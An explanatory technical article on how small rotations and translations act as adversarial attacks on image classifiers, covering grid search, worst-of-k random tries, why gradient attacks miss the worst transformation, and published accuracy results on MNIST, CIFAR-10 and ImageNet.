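# Small rotations and translations as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

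## What a rotation or translation attack is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a function from a vector of pixel values to a number from 1 to k, where each number stands for a class. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes. Researchers often also use two smaller datasets with 10 classes each, MNIST (28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles).

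Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple functions whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to lower a loss, a score that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker keeps the network fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines a changed picture as an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label from the original and it still looks similar to the original. Nobody has a formula for what looks similar to a person, so most research instead limits how much each pixel may change. A rotation or translation attack limits movement instead, so the attacker may only turn the picture by a few degrees and slide it by a few pixels.

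### The transformation

The attacker chooses an angle θ and two shifts, δu (horizontal) and δv (vertical). With the centre of the picture as the point (0, 0), the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u$$

$$v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The sine and cosine terms form a rotation matrix, which rotates each pixel's position about the centre. Adding δu and δv then shifts it. For example, with an angle of 10 degrees and a shift of (3, −2), a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre moves to about (98.5, 17.4) after the rotation and then to about (101.5, 15.4) after the shift.

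The attacker searches a set of allowed values, called the attack range, for the rotation angle θ and shifts δu and δv that maximize the loss on the correct label. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels on 299×299 ImageNet images).

Positions such as (101.5, 15.4) fall between pixels, so the software has to estimate values there. For each pixel of the new picture, it computes the position in the old picture that the pixel came from and estimates the value at that position. Bilinear interpolation does this by taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If the position is (10.3, 20.6), the pixel at (10, 21) gets a weight of 0.42, the one at (10, 20) gets 0.28, the one at (11, 21) gets 0.18 and the one at (11, 20) gets 0.12. The averaging blurs fine detail slightly,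 so an attack that includes a rotation nearly always changes sharpness a little too. Interpolation also makes the new picture vary continuously with the angle and the two shifts, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them.

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty, all of it in the corners. Engstrom and colleagues fill the gap with black in their main experiments. They also tested the attack with each picture placed on a larger black canvas, because the parts that leave the frame might have held the evidence for the label. Nothing could leave the larger frame, and the attack still worked. They also tried filling the gap by reflecting the picture around its border. A network trained with one kind of filling lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with the other, so some of the damage in any such experiment may come from an unfamiliar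 border rather than the movement of the object. A third option is to start from a larger photograph and move the window that cuts the picture out of it, so that real content fills the gap.

### Why pixel distance is the wrong yardstick

The usual limit on an adversarial example is a maximum Lp norm of the difference between the original image and the altered one. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the L∞ norm is the largest single difference. An attacker with an L∞ budget may alter every pixel, but none by more than the budget. A common budget is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or 8/255 on a scale of 0 to 1.

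When a 224×224 grey-scale picture whose left half is black and right half is white shifts one pixel to the right, the first white column turns black. Those 224 pixels each change by the full brightness range, so the L∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the 8/255 budget. The L2 distance is √224, or about 15, while noise that uses the whole budget on every pixel has an L2 size of only about 7. Nobody would notice the shift. The same shift would change almost no pixel noticeably in a photograph of a clear sky, so the distance depends on how much fine detail the picture has and is a poor measure of how far it moved.

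It is well known that a small movement of an image can be a large change in every Lp norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) is devoted to the mismatch between these norms and perceived similarity, and *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) illustrates it by plotting the L2 and L∞ distances between an MNIST digit and shifted copies of itself. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) adds that the L2 distance stops growing once an object on a plain background no longer overlaps its old position, so a slight shift and a large rotation combined with a shift can give exactly the same L2 distance from the original.

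Researchers partly disagree about how well Lp distance measures visual similarity. Engstrom and colleagues accept that two images close in an Lp norm look alike, but point out that images can also look alike without being close. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) disputes the first claim, because removing a few important edges can change what a person perceives even when the Lp distance is small. Only the second claim, on which they agree, matters for rotations and shifts, because a defence guaranteed to work within 8/255 may still fail against a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge.

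The two kinds of attack also differ in how many numbers the attacker chooses. For a 299×299 colour picture, an Lp attacker chooses 268,203, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A rotation and translation attacker chooses only three, which is few enough to try many combinations one after another.

Limits on movement also have a weakness. A one-pixel shift is invisible, but anyone can see that a picture has turned by 30 degrees. The rotated picture still shows the same object, but that is a looser standard of similarity than the one that made adversarial examples famous. Results for one-pixel shifts therefore support a different and more disturbing claim than results for a wide range of movements.

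### Invariance, and three kinds of shift

A classifier that no rotation or shift could fool would be invariant to them. If τ is a transformation, x is the picture and f is the function the network computes, then f is invariant when f(τx) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same when the picture is transformed. It is equivariant when f(τx) = τf(x), meaning the output undergoes the same transformation as the picture. A layer that marks where it detects a wheel ought to be equivariant, so if the car moves three pixels to the right, the marks should too. The label "car" ought to be invariant, and an equivariant layer can lead to an invariant label because the average of a map over all its positions does not depend on where the marks lie.

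Invariance may also hold for fewer inputs than the formula implies. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns that resemble the training images. Training on shifted copies of those images can produce partial invariance without full invariance.

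What counts as a shift varies from paper to paper, and the results do not carry over from one meaning to another.

In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Cyclic shifts are convenient for proofs because no pixels are lost and every shift can be undone, but cameras don't produce them. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. A crop shift imitates this. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) follow the standard ImageNet procedure of resizing the photograph to 256×256 pixels and cutting out a 224×224 window, and then move the window. Moving it one pixel to the right drops the leftmost column and adds a new column on the right. The new column may contain something relevant, so a guarantee for cyclic shifts doesn't cover crop shifts.

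A fractional shift moves the image by part of a pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) defines it by treating a row of pixels x[n] as samples, at spacing T, of a smooth signal z(t) that has no detail too fine for that spacing to capture. After a shift by Δ, the row consists of the values z(nT + Δ). Computing these values exactly requires sinc interpolation, which uses the whole row. Bilinear interpolation is an approximation that needs less computation, and the paper uses it, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, to imitate realistic small motion. A shift can be both fractional and cyclic, such as a cyclic shift by half a pixel.

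A network built to be invariant to one kind of shift can still change its predictions under another. Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to test a convolutional network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts. The worst one-pixel crop shift still changed its label for about 3% of the pictures, and for about 10% it changed which other picture the network's internal representation ranked as most similar. Michaeli and Soudry made a small vision transformer (a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another) invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. It kept all its predictions under those shifts but changed about one in eight under random half-pixel ones.

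### From the neocognitron to an attack

The expectation that position should not affect a network's output goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which describes the forerunner of today's convolutional networks. The neocognitron alternates two kinds of cells. The first kind detects a feature, such as a corner, at a particular place. The second kind responds if any of a group of neighbouring detectors responds, so its response doesn't change when the corner moves slightly. After several such stages, each cell in the last layer covers the whole input. Fukushima wrote that the response of this layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all".

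The evidence for this was a computer simulation with an input of 16×16 cells and five patterns, the digits 0 to 4, each shown 20 times at random positions. Each digit came to activate a single cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared. With all ten digits, the result depended on careful tuning, which Fukushima attributed to the network having too few cells. The simulation was impressive for 1980 but weak evidence for a general law. The intuition still passed to later convolutional networks, where it fails largely because those networks discard positions as they go deeper.

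As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard were the first to observe that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for pictures with tiny, carefully computed pixel changes, and looked for the smallest such change that alters the label. Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest geometric transformation that does so. Their program lays a grid over the possible shifts, rotations and changes of scale, starts from the untouched picture and works outwards until the label changes. To avoid the defect of L2 distance, they measure how far a transformation is from the start by adding up the small changes in the picture along the shortest path to it.

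On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard applied this to a convolutional network with three hidden layers. For images of average or below-average robustness, the transformed version that changed the label was hardly distinguishable from the original. The network was weak, with a 22.7% error rate on unmodified test images, so it was reasonable to hope that better networks would not have the same flaw. They offered their method as a way to measure and compare classifiers.

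Work in 2017 and 2018 turned small rotations and translations into an attack. Engstrom and colleagues showed that they cause near state-of-the-art networks to misclassify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that a few random tries are often enough. Others developed more elaborate versions at about the same time. Xiao and colleagues displaced individual pixels by smoothly varying amounts, Tramèr and Boneh added pixel noise to slightly rotated images, and Kanbak and colleagues developed the path distance into a gradient method. The simpler attack is arguably more worrying because it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

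Azulay and Weiss used no attacker. They moved random ImageNet pictures by one pixel in a way fixed beforehand and checked whether the network's top label changed. In one protocol they moved a crop window diagonally. In another they shrank the picture, placed it at a random spot in a 224×224 frame with black or a smooth fill around it, and moved it by one pixel. For some combinations of network and protocol, the label changed almost 30% of the time. The border also mattered here. For one version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the rate was 14% with the crop and 29% with the black surround. Azulay and Weiss concede that the networks had not seen small pictures on black backgrounds in training, so the crop figure is the fairer guide to ordinary use, though it is still high for a change that no person can see.

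Small rotations and translations are common in ordinary use. Objects in real images are rarely centred, hands shake, and consecutive video frames differ by a pixel or two. A classifier that fails on random small shifts is therefore unreliable for all its users, while one that fails only when somebody searches for an input that fools it is mainly a security problem. Engstrom and colleagues found that random transformations from their range, without any search, lowered a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

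Newer systems seem to have a related sensitivity. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, on pictures altered in 49 ways. Mild distortions that resample or warp the picture, such as upsampling and elastic warping, often hurt the models' performance more than noise or colour changes that look far more severe. This is only indirect evidence about rotations and shifts. The paper attributes the effect to the way the models divide a picture into patches, but that explanation is still a hypothesis.

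## Finding the worst transformation by grid search

An attacker has only an angle and two shifts to choose, so they can try a few hundred combinations and check whether any of them changes the network's label. Engstrom and colleagues tested standard classifiers this way in the 2019 published version of their paper. Several later papers copied their set-up, so its details matter for understanding those papers too.

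### The two procedures

Grid search takes one picture at a time and runs as follows:

1. List 31 evenly spaced angles from −30 to 30 degrees, which puts neighbouring angles 2 degrees apart.
2. List 5 evenly spaced horizontal shifts and 5 vertical ones. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 these are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. For 299×299 ImageNet pictures they are −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels.
3. Apply each of the 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations to the original picture and send the result to the network.
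4. Stop if the network gives a wrong label, because the attack has then succeeded.

Grid accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift. The grid includes no rotation with no shift, so a picture that the network mislabels without any transformation also counts as an error. Grid accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

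Worst-of-k replaces the fixed list with random draws:

1. Draw k combinations at random, with every angle and shift in the attack range equally likely.
2. Apply each one to the original picture and send the results to the network.
3. Keep the combination with the highest loss and check whether the network mislabels it.

Step 3 has a small flaw, because the transformation with the highest loss doesn't always cause an error. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose one rotation leaves the correct label at 40% and raises a wrong one to 50%, while another leaves the correct label at 35% and spreads the rest thinly over many labels. The second rotation has the higher loss, but only the first causes an error. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* avoids this problem by ranking every transformation that causes an error above every one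 that doesn't, and using the loss only to break ties.

Both procedures need only the network's outputs for pictures that the attacker chooses, whereas a first-order attack needs the whole network to compute gradients. The choice of pictures doesn't depend on earlier outputs, so the attacker could prepare all ten pictures of a worst-of-10 attack before contacting the network. Engstrom and colleagues suggest the worst-of-10 attack as a baseline for other attacks that use only queries.

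Grid search is practical only because there are so few parameters. Testing a network on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet can take almost 39 million runs of the network, and each added parameter multiplies that number by the number of values tried for it. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* also allows shearing and separate changes of width and height. With five values for each of these three extra parameters, the grid would grow from 775 points to 96,875. Worst-of-k needs only k runs per picture, regardless of the number of parameters. On MNIST, with all six parameters free, ten random draws reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0.16%, and 100 draws reduced it to zero.

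*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* compared random draws with an evolution strategy, a search that learns from its earlier tries. The strategy draws each new transformation from a bell curve centred on the worst one so far, widening the curve after a success and narrowing it after a failure. With only rotations and shifts allowed, it was the weaker attack on a standard MNIST network, leaving accuracy at 37.6% after ten tries and 37.9% after 100, compared with 27.2% after ten uniformly random draws. The paper's tentative explanation is that the worst transformations usually lie near the edges of the attack range, which the bell curve may not explore well.

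### Results for standard networks

Engstrom and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST, a standard ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, each trained in the usual way for its architecture. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
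| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search, rotations and shifts | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |

The MNIST network shows most clearly why average and worst-case performance need separate tests. Its accuracy drops only about 5 percentage points under a random transformation, but for nearly three in four digits, at least one transformation on the grid makes the network misclassify the digit.

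Rotations do more damage than shifts on all three datasets. The grid has 31 angles and 25 shifts, so the number of tries explains little of the difference. But the two ranges are not equally wide. Turning a 299×299 picture by 30 degrees moves a pixel in the middle of an edge by about 77 pixels. The largest shift on the grid, 24 pixels both across and down, moves every pixel by about 34. Pixels near the centre move much less under rotation. The table therefore shows that this range of rotations is more harmful than this range of shifts, not that networks handle rotation worse than translation in general.

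At least 35% of MNIST test digits fail only when the attacker rotates and shifts them at once. At least 61% survive both the rotation-only grid and the shift-only grid (89.8 + 71.0 − 99.3, since both groups of survivors lie within the 99.3% that the network classifies correctly at the start), but only 26% survive the full grid. On ImageNet, at most 14% of the pictures fail only under a combination, because 45% survive rotations alone and 31% survive the full grid.

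On MNIST, these figures depend quite a lot on the network. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* used the same attack range on a different small convolutional network, and grid search reduced its accuracy from 99.05% on clean images to 0.00%. That network ended in fully connected layers, which treat every position separately. Engstrom and colleagues' network averaged its final feature maps over all positions, which may explain some of its advantage.

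The CIFAR-10 result is more consistent. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained a ResNet-32 five times and found that accuracy fell on average from 92.1% to 9.5%. It fell from 70.2% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, and from 95.5% to 18.9% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The figures vary by several points between networks, but all these standard networks lost most of their accuracy.

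### The black-canvas test

Engstrom and colleagues ran a version of the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which they padded the images with black so that no part left the frame. They trained new networks on the padded images, so the black border was already in the training data. Grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

Classifiers can therefore fail even when no image content is lost, but lost content did contribute to some failures. With the canvas, shifts alone lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 8 points, compared with 26 without it. Rotations did more damage with the canvas, leaving only 12.4% accuracy, about half the figure without it.

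On ImageNet, adding the canvas lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 28.0% under shifts alone and from 45.0% to 23.8% under rotations alone. The reason is unclear, but it cannot be that the border was unfamiliar, because these networks had trained on black borders.

### Why ten random tries go so far

Worst-of-10 uses 10 queries where grid search may use 775, and still achieves 81% of grid search's damage on CIFAR-10 (a loss of 72 points instead of 90), 63% on ImageNet and 35% on MNIST. The reason is simple probability. Suppose a fraction p of all the transformations in the range fools the network on a given picture. One random try misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one try succeeds is

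$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 20% of an image's transformations fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of ten random tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If 5% do, the chance is 40%, and if only 1% do, it is just under 10%. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needs 14 tries if 20% of the transformations work and 299 if 1% do.

Engstrom and colleagues counted how many grid points make the network misclassify each image. The number is small for most images, but for a sizeable minority it is at least a fifth of the grid. On MNIST, this minority is about 10% of the digits that the network classifies correctly without any transformation. Ten random tries fool the network on most of these digits but fail on many of the others, which is why worst-of-10 is a much weaker attack than grid search on MNIST.

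The same formula shows that the weakness varies widely between pictures, with some failing under almost any transformation and others under almost none. The CIFAR-10 network is 60.9% accurate after one random transformation, so on average about 39% of transformations cause an error. If that fraction were the same for every picture, accuracy on the worst of ten random transformations would be 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, but it is actually 20.1%. On ImageNet the calculation predicts 1.0% and the actual accuracy is 47.8%. The gap is partly due to the 24% of pictures that the network mislabels even without a transformation.

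This makes worst-of-k a poor final test of a defense. A network can score well against ten random tries if only a few transformations of each picture fool it, even when nearly every picture has at least one. Worst-of-k is better as an attack that needs little compute, or as a quick check for weakness. A low score is enough to show that a network is weak, but a high score needs to be checked with a grid search.

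### What falls between the grid points

Grid search can miss the worst transformation. The attacker may choose any angle and any shift in the range, but the grid tests only 775 combinations, so grid accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The gap between the two depends on how finely the grid covers the range.

The grid covers the possible transformations fairly well on CIFAR-10, where neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart and a 2-degree step moves the edge of the picture by about half a pixel. It is much coarser on ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart and the same step moves the edge by about 5 pixels. There, the grid tries 25 of the 2,401 (49 × 49) whole-pixel shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction, or about 1%. Azulay and Weiss found that a shift of a single pixel can be enough to change the predicted label, so the grid may miss shifts that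 cause errors.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the angles that fool ImageNet networks for 50 random pictures, and found that these angles form separate patches with safe angles between them. A picture classified correctly at 10 and 12 degrees could be misclassified at 11.

Yang and colleagues tested some of their networks with a finer grid of 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle. This makes 7,500 points, with shifts about 0.7 pixels apart and angles about 0.8 degrees apart. The finer grid lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 (in the worst case from 68.1% to 65.7%), by 1.4 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than one point on SVHN. The ranking of the networks stayed the same. They concluded that the coarse grid was good enough and kept it for their other experiments.

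That conclusion is reasonable for the networks they checked, but those had all trained on worst-of-10 transformations and worked on 32×32 pictures, so it doesn't necessarily extend to others. A finer grid would make little difference to the standard CIFAR-10 result, since an accuracy of 2.8% can't fall by more than 2.8 points. It could matter more for the standard ImageNet network, which still has 31.4% accuracy and whose grid is by far the coarsest in pixels. Testing every whole-pixel shift at all 31 angles would take 74,431 queries per picture, 96 times as many as the usual grid.

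In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested 2,511 combinations of shift and rotation. These combined 31 angles with a 9 × 9 grid of shifts, spaced 4 pixels apart and no larger than 16 pixels. They used 1,000 ImageNet images to limit the computation. Both the ResNets and the vision transformers were vulnerable.

### Is 30 degrees small?

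A 30-degree rotation is small only in the sense that it doesn't change the correct label. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits by hand to keep the images visually similar, and *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* chose its limits for shearing and scaling so that a person can still clearly identify the label at the extremes. The limits apply to each parameter separately, so an attacker can combine the largest rotation with the largest horizontal and vertical shifts.

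Yang and colleagues give a more principled way to choose the range. They argue that a classifier need not handle rotations that hardly occur, such as an upside-down tower, or ones that would mislead people too. To find the limit, they suggest measuring the range of angles over which people take about the same time to label a picture correctly.

They also point out that nobody knows how far a test picture is already tilted. Suppose people can easily recognise an object tilted by up to 15 degrees either way. A photograph that shows it at −15 degrees can be rotated by 30 degrees and stay within that range, so a search must allow 30 degrees both ways to cover every acceptable view of every photograph. But the same search will also rotate a photograph that starts at 15 degrees to 45, which is outside the range the network was meant to handle. Some of the errors in a ±30-degree grid may therefore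 be unfair, and how many depends on how tilted the original photographs are.

Widening the range cannot raise the true worst-case accuracy, because the wider range contains every transformation in the narrower one. How quickly accuracy falls has to be measured, and the table above doesn't show this because it uses one range throughout. Michaeli and Soudry provide some evidence for shifts, using XCiT-Small, a vision transformer with 26 million parameters, and the smaller XCiT-Nano. They first tried all 169 whole-pixel cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction on 224×224 ImageNet pictures. XCiT-Small fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and XCiT-Nano from 70.4% to 50.9%. They then tried 169 shifts in half-pixel steps, which reach only 3 pixels in each direction, and accuracy was nearly as low, at 71.3% and 52.9%.

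So shifts of up to 3 pixels, little more than 1% of the picture's width, cause most of the accuracy loss that shifts of up to 6 pixels do. The comparison is imperfect because the half-pixel steps add fractional shifts that the whole-pixel grid lacks, and these may cause errors of their own. Still, it suggests that generous limits don't explain the whole problem. A similar test for angles, with grids of 2, 5, 10 and 30 degrees on the same network, would be a useful complement.

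### Where the numbers stand for newer classifiers

The XCiT results, from October 2025, are also a fair indication of how well shift attacks work on more recent networks, although XCiT is a 2021 design and cyclic shifts only approximate camera movement. The transformer classifies 82% of ImageNet images correctly, but its accuracy falls by 11 points when an attacker can shift each image by up to 6 pixels. The results are exact for whole-pixel cyclic shifts in this range because the grid includes all of them.

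The 70.9% figure can't be compared directly with the 31.4% from 2019 to measure progress, because the earlier attack included rotations. The older shift-only figure, 60.4% for ResNet-50, isn't directly comparable either, because that attack used shifts four times as long on a much coarser grid and filled the edges with black instead of wrapping them. Bhojanapalli and colleagues searched over both rotations and shifts, but on 2021 networks.

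Other figures need careful reading because the attack is weaker than its name suggests. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports a worst-of-30 attack with shifts of up to 15 pixels, but chooses one worst shift for each batch of 64 pictures. This will miss many pictures that the model would misclassify under a different shift. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on batch size, and adds a run on 2,000 pictures with a separate search for each picture.

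Some recent work measures only the average effect of shifts, which can't replace a worst-case figure. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that VGG16, an older convolutional network, loses 0.09 in accuracy on average when ImageNet pictures move away from the centre, and that a modified version loses 0.05.

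## Why gradient attacks miss the worst rotation or shift

Attacks that change pixels usually follow the gradient of the loss, because nobody can try every combination of changes to 268,203 pixel values. The same method can search for rotations and shifts, but it finds far fewer errors than grid search does, and fewer than trying ten random rotations and shifts does.

### The first-order attack step by step

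For each picture, the attack of Engstrom and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw a random angle and two random shifts from the attack range.
2. Transform the original picture with them and run the network to get the loss on the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient, which here is only three numbers: the rates at which the loss changes with the angle and with each shift.
4. Move the angle and the shifts one small step in the direction that raises the loss. The step is 0.01 times the parameter range, which Yang and colleagues implement as 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels on 32×32 pictures.
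5. If a value has left the attack range, put it back at the nearest limit. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent", the usual name of the method.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 200 steps, then check the label.

The gradient in step 3 comes from the chain rule. Let x′ᵢ be the value of pixel i in the new picture, and (aᵢ, bᵢ) the position in the original picture where the software reads that value. Then

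$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\left(\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial b_i}\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

∂L/∂x′ᵢ is the gradient that an ordinary pixel attack uses. ∂x′ᵢ/∂aᵢ is how fast the interpolated value changes as the reading position slides sideways. At position (10.3, 20.6), it is 0.4 times the difference between pixels (11, 20) and (10, 20), plus 0.6 times the difference between pixels (11, 21) and (10, 21). ∂aᵢ/∂θ is how fast the reading position moves as the picture turns. It depends on the distance from the centre. For example, a one-degree turn moves a position 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels. The shifts have similar formulas.

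The attack takes 200 steps of up to 0.3 degrees each. These can add up to 60 degrees, the full width of the range, so the attack doesn't fail because its steps are too short to cross the range.

### How much it misses

The table compares the first-order attack with the earlier results for the standard networks of Engstrom and colleagues. As before, each figure is the percentage of test pictures that the network labels correctly.

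| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| First-order attack, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The first-order attack lowers accuracy by between a quarter and a third as much as grid search does. Its 200 gradient steps also take 40 times as long as ten random tries, if a backward pass through the network takes about as long as a forward pass.

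On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a single random transformation leaves accuracy at 60.9% and 63.4%, respectively, about the same as the first-order attack. The attack's 200 steps therefore gave no measurable improvement over a random start on these datasets.

The first-order attack can look even weaker on networks trained on rotated and shifted pictures. One such ImageNet network had 66.0% accuracy on unmodified pictures, 66.1% under the first-order attack, and 32.9% under grid search. Testing it only with gradients would have suggested that rotations and shifts did not reduce its accuracy at all.

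Yang and colleagues also found that, for networks trained against gradient-based rotations and shifts, grid search lowered accuracy much more than a gradient attack did. The accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.8% to 89.9% under the gradient attack and to 69.7% under grid search. They call the accuracy under the gradient attack a very loose upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

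How much the attack misses depends on the network. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked networks that had trained on small pixel perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the first-order attack cut such a network's accuracy from 80.2% to 33.2%, which is 63% of the accuracy loss that grid search caused. On MNIST, the same kind of training made the gap between the attacks larger, with accuracy at 81.2% under the first-order attack and 1.2% under grid search, so pixel training may not smooth the loss in general.

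### Low peaks and flat regions

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images as a function of the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many local maxima (points where every small move lowers the loss), most of them far below the highest. The MNIST surfaces have fewer local maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack no direction.

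A one-dimensional example shows how this defeats gradient ascent. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and the attacker may only turn the picture. The label is then wrong when the correct class has a probability below one half, which means a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the loss takes these values and changes in a straight line between them:

| Angle (degrees) | −30 | −14 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 30 |
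|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At 0 degrees the loss is 0.25, and it rises as the angle becomes negative. Gradient ascent in steps of 0.3 degrees reaches the peak at −14 degrees after about 47 steps and then moves back and forth across it. The loss at this peak is 0.6, so the correct class still has a probability of 55% and the attack fails. A grid search that tests every 2 degrees finds errors at 8, 10, 12 and 14 degrees, where the loss is 0.9, 1.7, 1.7 and 0.9.

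Starting gradient ascent from a random angle helps only a little. Ascent reaches the high peak if it starts between 6 and 16 degrees, which is one sixth of the range. It ends at the low peak if it starts below 6 degrees (60% of the range), and it never moves if it starts above 16 degrees (23%), because the loss there is flat. The angles that cause an error run from about 7.5 to 14.5 degrees, or 12% of the range, so ten angles chosen at random have a 71% chance of including at least one of them.

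Real images can be harder for gradient ascent than this example, because the angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges. To get from one range to another, gradient ascent would have to pass through angles where the loss is lower, but it only moves toward higher loss.

The loss isn't concave for pixel attacks either, yet gradients work well there. Engstrom and colleagues point out one reason, which is that the local maxima of a pixel attack tend to have similar, high values, so it matters little which one the attack reaches. The other reason is probably the number of parameters. At a local maximum, the loss must fall in every direction. Suppose that at a point where the gradient is zero, the loss is equally likely to curve up or down along each parameter, independently of the others. With three parameters, it curves down along all of them in one case out of eight. With 268,203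 parameters, this practically never happens, so there is nearly always a way to increase the loss. Real losses don't follow this simple model, and Engstrom and colleagues say only that the small number of parameters "seems" to make the local maxima such an obstacle. But the model explains why having fewer parameters, which makes grid search easy, can make gradient ascent harder.

These results come from one version of the attack, with a single random start and a fixed step size. They show that this attack is a poor test, and they make it likely, though not certain, that other attacks relying on gradients alone will also do poorly.

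### The kink in bilinear interpolation

Bilinear interpolation creates a separate problem for gradients at the unmodified picture. Take three neighbouring pixels in a row with values a, b and c, and shift the row by a fraction t of a pixel. For t between −1 and 1, the middle pixel becomes

$$b + t\,\frac{c-a}{2} + |t|\,\frac{a-2b+c}{2}$$

The absolute value gives this function a kink at t = 0, where the slope is b − a on one side and c − b on the other. A gradient has only one slope for each parameter, so it cannot describe both sides. For example, if the row crosses a thin bright line, with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the formula reduces to 0.8 − 0.6|t|. A half-pixel shift either way darkens the pixel to 0.5, but the average of the two slopes at t = 0 is zero.

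Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, a preprint, worked out what this does to a classifier's decision. They use the margin, which is the network's score for its predicted class minus its score for a rival class. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, U a direction in the space of angles and shifts, and s the size of the transformation. For small s, the change in the picture multiplied by g is

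$$Z_s(U) = s\left\{\ell^\top U + H(U)\right\} + O(s^2)$$

$$H(U) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p g_p\left(|h_p|\,\Delta_{xx}x_p + |v_p|\,\Delta_{yy}x_p\right)$$

ℓᵀU is the linear part, which a gradient can capture. In H, hₚ and vₚ are the horizontal and vertical distances that pixel p's reading position moves per unit of s, and Δₓₓxₚ and Δᵧᵧxₚ are the second differences a − 2b + c along the row and the column. H grows in proportion to s, as the linear part does, so omitting it causes an error of the same order as the effect itself. H has the same value for U and −U, so no linear term can represent it. The terms of H can cancel because g is positive at some pixels and negative at others.

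The rotation and the shifts also interact in H. At a pixel where the rotation moves the reading position to the right and a shift moves it equally far to the left, the position does not change and the kink has no effect. Measuring the two effects separately and adding them would count the kink twice there.

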